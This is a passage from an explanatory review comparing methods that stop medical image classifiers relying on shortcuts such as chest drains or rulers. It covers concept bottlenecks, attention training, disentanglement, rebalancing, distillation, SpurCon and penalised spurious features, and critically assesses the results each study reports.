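The robot experiment shows one reason corrections might disappoint. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Across the rule's own concepts and the list people could make from a sample, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved 11%. The language model made most of its mistakes on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

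The damage from detection errors also depends on how the second step combines the scores. In another task, Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. One wrong concept is enough to make a model reject a valid board. If errors are independent and each detector is wrong 1% of the time, the model will reject 24% of valid boards. At a 3% error rate, it will reject 56%. A weighted sum of findings is less sensitive to a single error, but a diagnosis that requires several findings together would have the same weakness.

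Even so, the concept model did far better than an ordinary network. With blurry images and a required accuracy of 99%, it could decide 59% of boards without help, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. Concepts help most when the answer follows from a rule about those concepts, as it nearly does when radiologists grade knee arthritis.

### Gaps in the list of concepts

A model can also score concepts accurately but have an incomplete list of them. The robots had ten types of foot, five pointed and five flat, and the rule depended on whether the feet were pointed. The training sample contained only six of the ten types, so a list based on that sample omitted the other four, which appeared on 40% of the test robots. With every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck model was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest. A model that used the concepts in the rule was right on 91% and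 93%, respectively.

An ordinary network scored 88% overall, about two points more than the corrected model with the incomplete list. Medical lists could have similar gaps if experts compile them at a clinic that rarely sees certain forms of a disease.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three designs that let information from the image bypass the listed concepts. With the incomplete list and perfect corrections, none beat the ordinary network. In one of them, a probe trained on robots with the new feet identified the missing foot shape with 99% accuracy, so the model had encoded it. But probes trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, so the model had not learned to use the information in that form. These designs also let shortcuts bypass the concepts.

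Restricting the weights can backfire too. The researchers required the weight on knees to be zero or positive. This seemed reasonable because both types of robot could have knees, but the true weight was negative. The restriction made the model more accurate before corrections, because it stopped using a knee score that was only a guess. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the restriction. A radiologist's map of allowed links, like the one in XpertCausal, could also make corrections less useful if it ruled out a real link to a concept that the detector measured badly.

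### Training models to look in the right place

A less demanding approach is to make a model focus on the regions experts examine, without specifying which concepts it should find there. Viviano and colleagues reported in 2021 that improving where a model focuses need not improve its performance at new sites. The glaucoma networks suggest one reason, since a model can focus on the optic disc and still measure the wrong property of it.

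Some evidence does link better attention to higher accuracy. As He and colleagues' adjustments made their models more accurate on new collections, saliency maps for example images became more focused on the object being classified. But the adjustments caused both changes, so this doesn't show that better attention improves accuracy.

Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, compared several ways of directing attention in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into a grid of patches. They used breast ultrasounds, skin images and chest X-rays with a possible pneumothorax. They found the patch that most resembled each network's overall summary of the image and checked whether it fell inside a box drawn around the lesion. The table averages the results over the three collections.

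| Training | Accuracy | Top patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 85.5% | 16.8% |
| Matching images to text first | 85.3% | 41.0% |
| Outlining the lesion as well as diagnosing | 87.2% | 17.2% |
| Matching altered copies of images first | 80.5% | 13.8% |

Training models to match images to text greatly improved where their attention fell but barely changed their accuracy. Training them to outline lesions gave the best accuracy but hardly changed how often the top patch fell inside the box. These averages don't support Bai and colleagues' claim that all three methods steered attention towards lesions and that their models achieved superior accuracy.

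The accuracy comparison also depends on which figure is used for the diagnosis-only network on pneumothorax, since the paper gives both 84.7% and 78.9%. The table uses 84.7%, which the paper lists beside the other methods. With 78.9%, matching images to text would be about 1.7 points ahead.

The image-text network, BiomedCLIP, had also learned from 15 million pairs of images and text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. An older convolutional network placed its top region inside the box 68.5% of the time and was 87.1% accurate, so the choice of network mattered more than any of the three training methods. Because all the test images came from the same collections as the training images, these results can't contradict Viviano's finding about new sites.

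### Separating the disease from the confounder

Other remedies target the shortcut directly and need no expert concepts. One is disentanglement, which Müller and Berens tested on the effusion data described above. It divides a network's internal features into two groups, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and trains the network to minimise

prediction errors + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two groups depend on each other and λ sets how much that counts. Some measures of D, such as distance correlation, are zero only if the groups are statistically independent. If the method works, the disease features say nothing about the patient's sex.

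The researchers also tested rebalancing and adversarial training, which is a form of the unlearning that other teams tried on skin images. Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations, here women with an effusion and men without one, until they are no longer rare in training. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the disease features, where 50% is chance.

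| Method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, link reversed | Sex read from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information (another measure of D) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

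Rebalancing alone did about as well as the best disentanglement methods, and the top results differed by less than the variation between training runs. Rebalancing also left noticeably more information about sex in the features, which is another case of a network encoding a trait without relying on it much.

Disentanglement had a clearer advantage on eye scans with an artificial pattern added. When the link was reversed, rebalancing alone scored 0.90, while rebalancing combined with distance correlation scored 0.98. The remedies generally helped most when the link was strong. Müller and Berens caution that a network may switch to another shortcut once training removes the first.

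### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* uses a "teacher" network to guide a "student" network. Developers first train the teacher on a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut. They then train the student on the larger, flawed collection and penalise it when its predictions differ from the teacher's. The penalty applies to predictions from intermediate layers as well as to the final answer, so it can discourage a shortcut from the early layers onwards.

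The researchers planted a cue in every Stanford X-ray that showed a pneumothorax and in no others. They trained the teacher on a separate 20% of the images, without the cue. The table gives AUCs on X-rays without the cue from another institution.

| Training | Noise over the whole image | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without the cue | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
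| Images with the cue, no teacher | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| Images with the cue, with teacher | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |

The student did about as well as a network trained without the cue. On skin images from an outside collection, the student scored 0.666 to 0.727 and the other network scored 0.677.

The student had an advantage over the other methods because only its training used images that broke the link between cue and disease, but how it used them also mattered. On test X-rays containing the cue, the AUC was 0.606 to 0.684 when the researchers applied the penalty only to the final answer, and roughly 0.69 to 0.76 when they also applied it to intermediate layers.

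The student still relied partly on the noise as a shortcut. Its sensitivity differed by 38 percentage points between X-rays with and without the noise, compared with 13 points for the network trained on clean images.

Methods that give more weight to rare or misclassified images did badly here, unlike rebalancing in the effusion study. When 95% of the diseased images had the fixed square, one of these methods left a sensitivity gap of 98 points and another left 95, compared with 9 for the student. Only about 60 diseased training images lacked the square, which may have been too few to learn from.

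### Pulling matched images together

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used contrastive training, which adjusts a network so that chosen pairs of images have more similar features. It most strongly pulls together pairs from the same patient with the same diagnosis but a different cue, such as two X-rays of a pneumothorax, one with a medical device and one without. If the features of those two images become almost identical, the classifier can't use the device to tell them apart.

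The method trains only a small network on top of BiomedCLIP's features. A person labels 40 images for whether the cue is present, and software estimates the labels for the rest by similarity.

The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of diagnosis and cue it handles worst. In the X-ray training data, the cue was a medical device, and about 98% of the images followed the link between devices and pneumothorax. In the skin cancer data, the cue was a ruler.

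| Method | Pneumothorax and devices | Skin cancer and rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| The same classifier, with rare groups given more weight | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 65.0% |

Reweighting the rare groups accounted for nearly all the improvement on X-rays. SpurCon beat three earlier methods by a wider margin, but those methods did not start from BiomedCLIP, so reweighting is the fairer comparison.

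The larger gain on skin images is uncertain because one of the four test groups held only 27 melanomas. SpurCon's overall accuracy on these images was 80.3%, compared with 98.2% for the simple classifier, but the higher figure is misleading because nearly all the lesions were benign and the simple classifier got every case in one group wrong. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the hand-marked images, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell to 58.9%, about the same as with reweighting.

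### Penalising features that seem spurious

SpurCon still needs someone to name the cue. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this. They applied a sparse autoencoder to an existing chest X-ray network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's features as a much longer list, with only a few active at once, and the new features are often easier to interpret. They kept the 120 new features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to score how likely each was to mark something other than evidence of the disease.

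It gave high scores to features that responded to chest drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image. The researchers used the high-scoring features to find the directions in the network's internal features that corresponded to these cues. They then trained a new final classifier to minimise

diagnostic error + λ × average of ν²

where ν measures how much the output depends on those directions. The network still encodes the drain, but training discourages the classifier from using it.

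Every training X-ray with a pneumothorax showed a drain, and no other training X-ray did. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The same classifier trained on data balanced for drains reached 56.0%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Several versions of the penalty did at least as well as balancing. But each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points.

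The process was also only partly automatic. The language model did not know which X-rays had drains, but the researchers had balanced the 600 images used to find the directions, and the images used to tune the method, by drain status. A developer who didn't suspect drains could not have balanced the images this way.

The researchers kept the main network fixed in the X-ray test but let the whole network change in an experiment with bird photographs. There, the background information moved to a different direction, where the penalty no longer applied. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. Removing the shortcut also shifted the saliency maps from the background to the bird, whereas attention training tries to remove the shortcut by changing the model's attention.

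### Comparisons between concepts and their rivals

The remedies differ in how much developers need to know about the shortcut beforehand.

| Approach | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement or rebalancing | A label for the confounder on every training image |
| SpurCon | A named cue, marked on about 40 images |
| Distillation | A small set of images known to be free of the shortcut |
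| Penalising spurious features | No named cue in principle, but the X-ray test used drain labels for balancing and tuning |
| Concept bottleneck | No named cue, but a list of expert concepts and labelled images to train the detectors |

Concept bottlenecks therefore have their clearest potential advantage when nobody knows what the shortcut is. That advantage depends on training the detectors on images where the shortcut doesn't also predict the concepts. KnoBo's detectors learned from separate collections, which may be one reason it did well.

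All four rival methods have results on Stanford X-rays, but the results aren't comparable enough to rank the methods. Even the two studies that report worst-group accuracy for pneumothorax used different tasks. Nadir and colleagues used 34,200 images for training and tuning and counted any medical device as the cue, while Fel and colleagues trained on 1,152 images and counted only chest drains.

None of the four studies included a concept bottleneck model. Müller and Berens list such models among existing remedies but did not benchmark them. Koh and colleagues compared concept models with ordinary networks on bird images, and KnoBo's developers did so on X-rays and skin images. In the robot and Sudoku tests, researchers compared concept models with other concept designs.

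No published study seems to have trained a concept bottleneck, a rebalanced classifier and these newer remedies on the same confounded medical images, starting from the same features, and tested them all at another hospital. Such a comparison should include rebalancing because it takes little extra work and came close to the best method in two of the studies. A fair test would also include a second shortcut that the developers had not been told about. Methods that need a label for the shortcut could not directly correct for it, while a concept model might resist it if its detectors were sound.

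Developers could also combine the approaches by applying disentanglement or distillation to a bottleneck's concept detectors, since the targets in these experiments, effusion and pneumothorax, are themselves findings that a bottleneck could use. None of these studies tested whether that would make the final diagnosis more robust.
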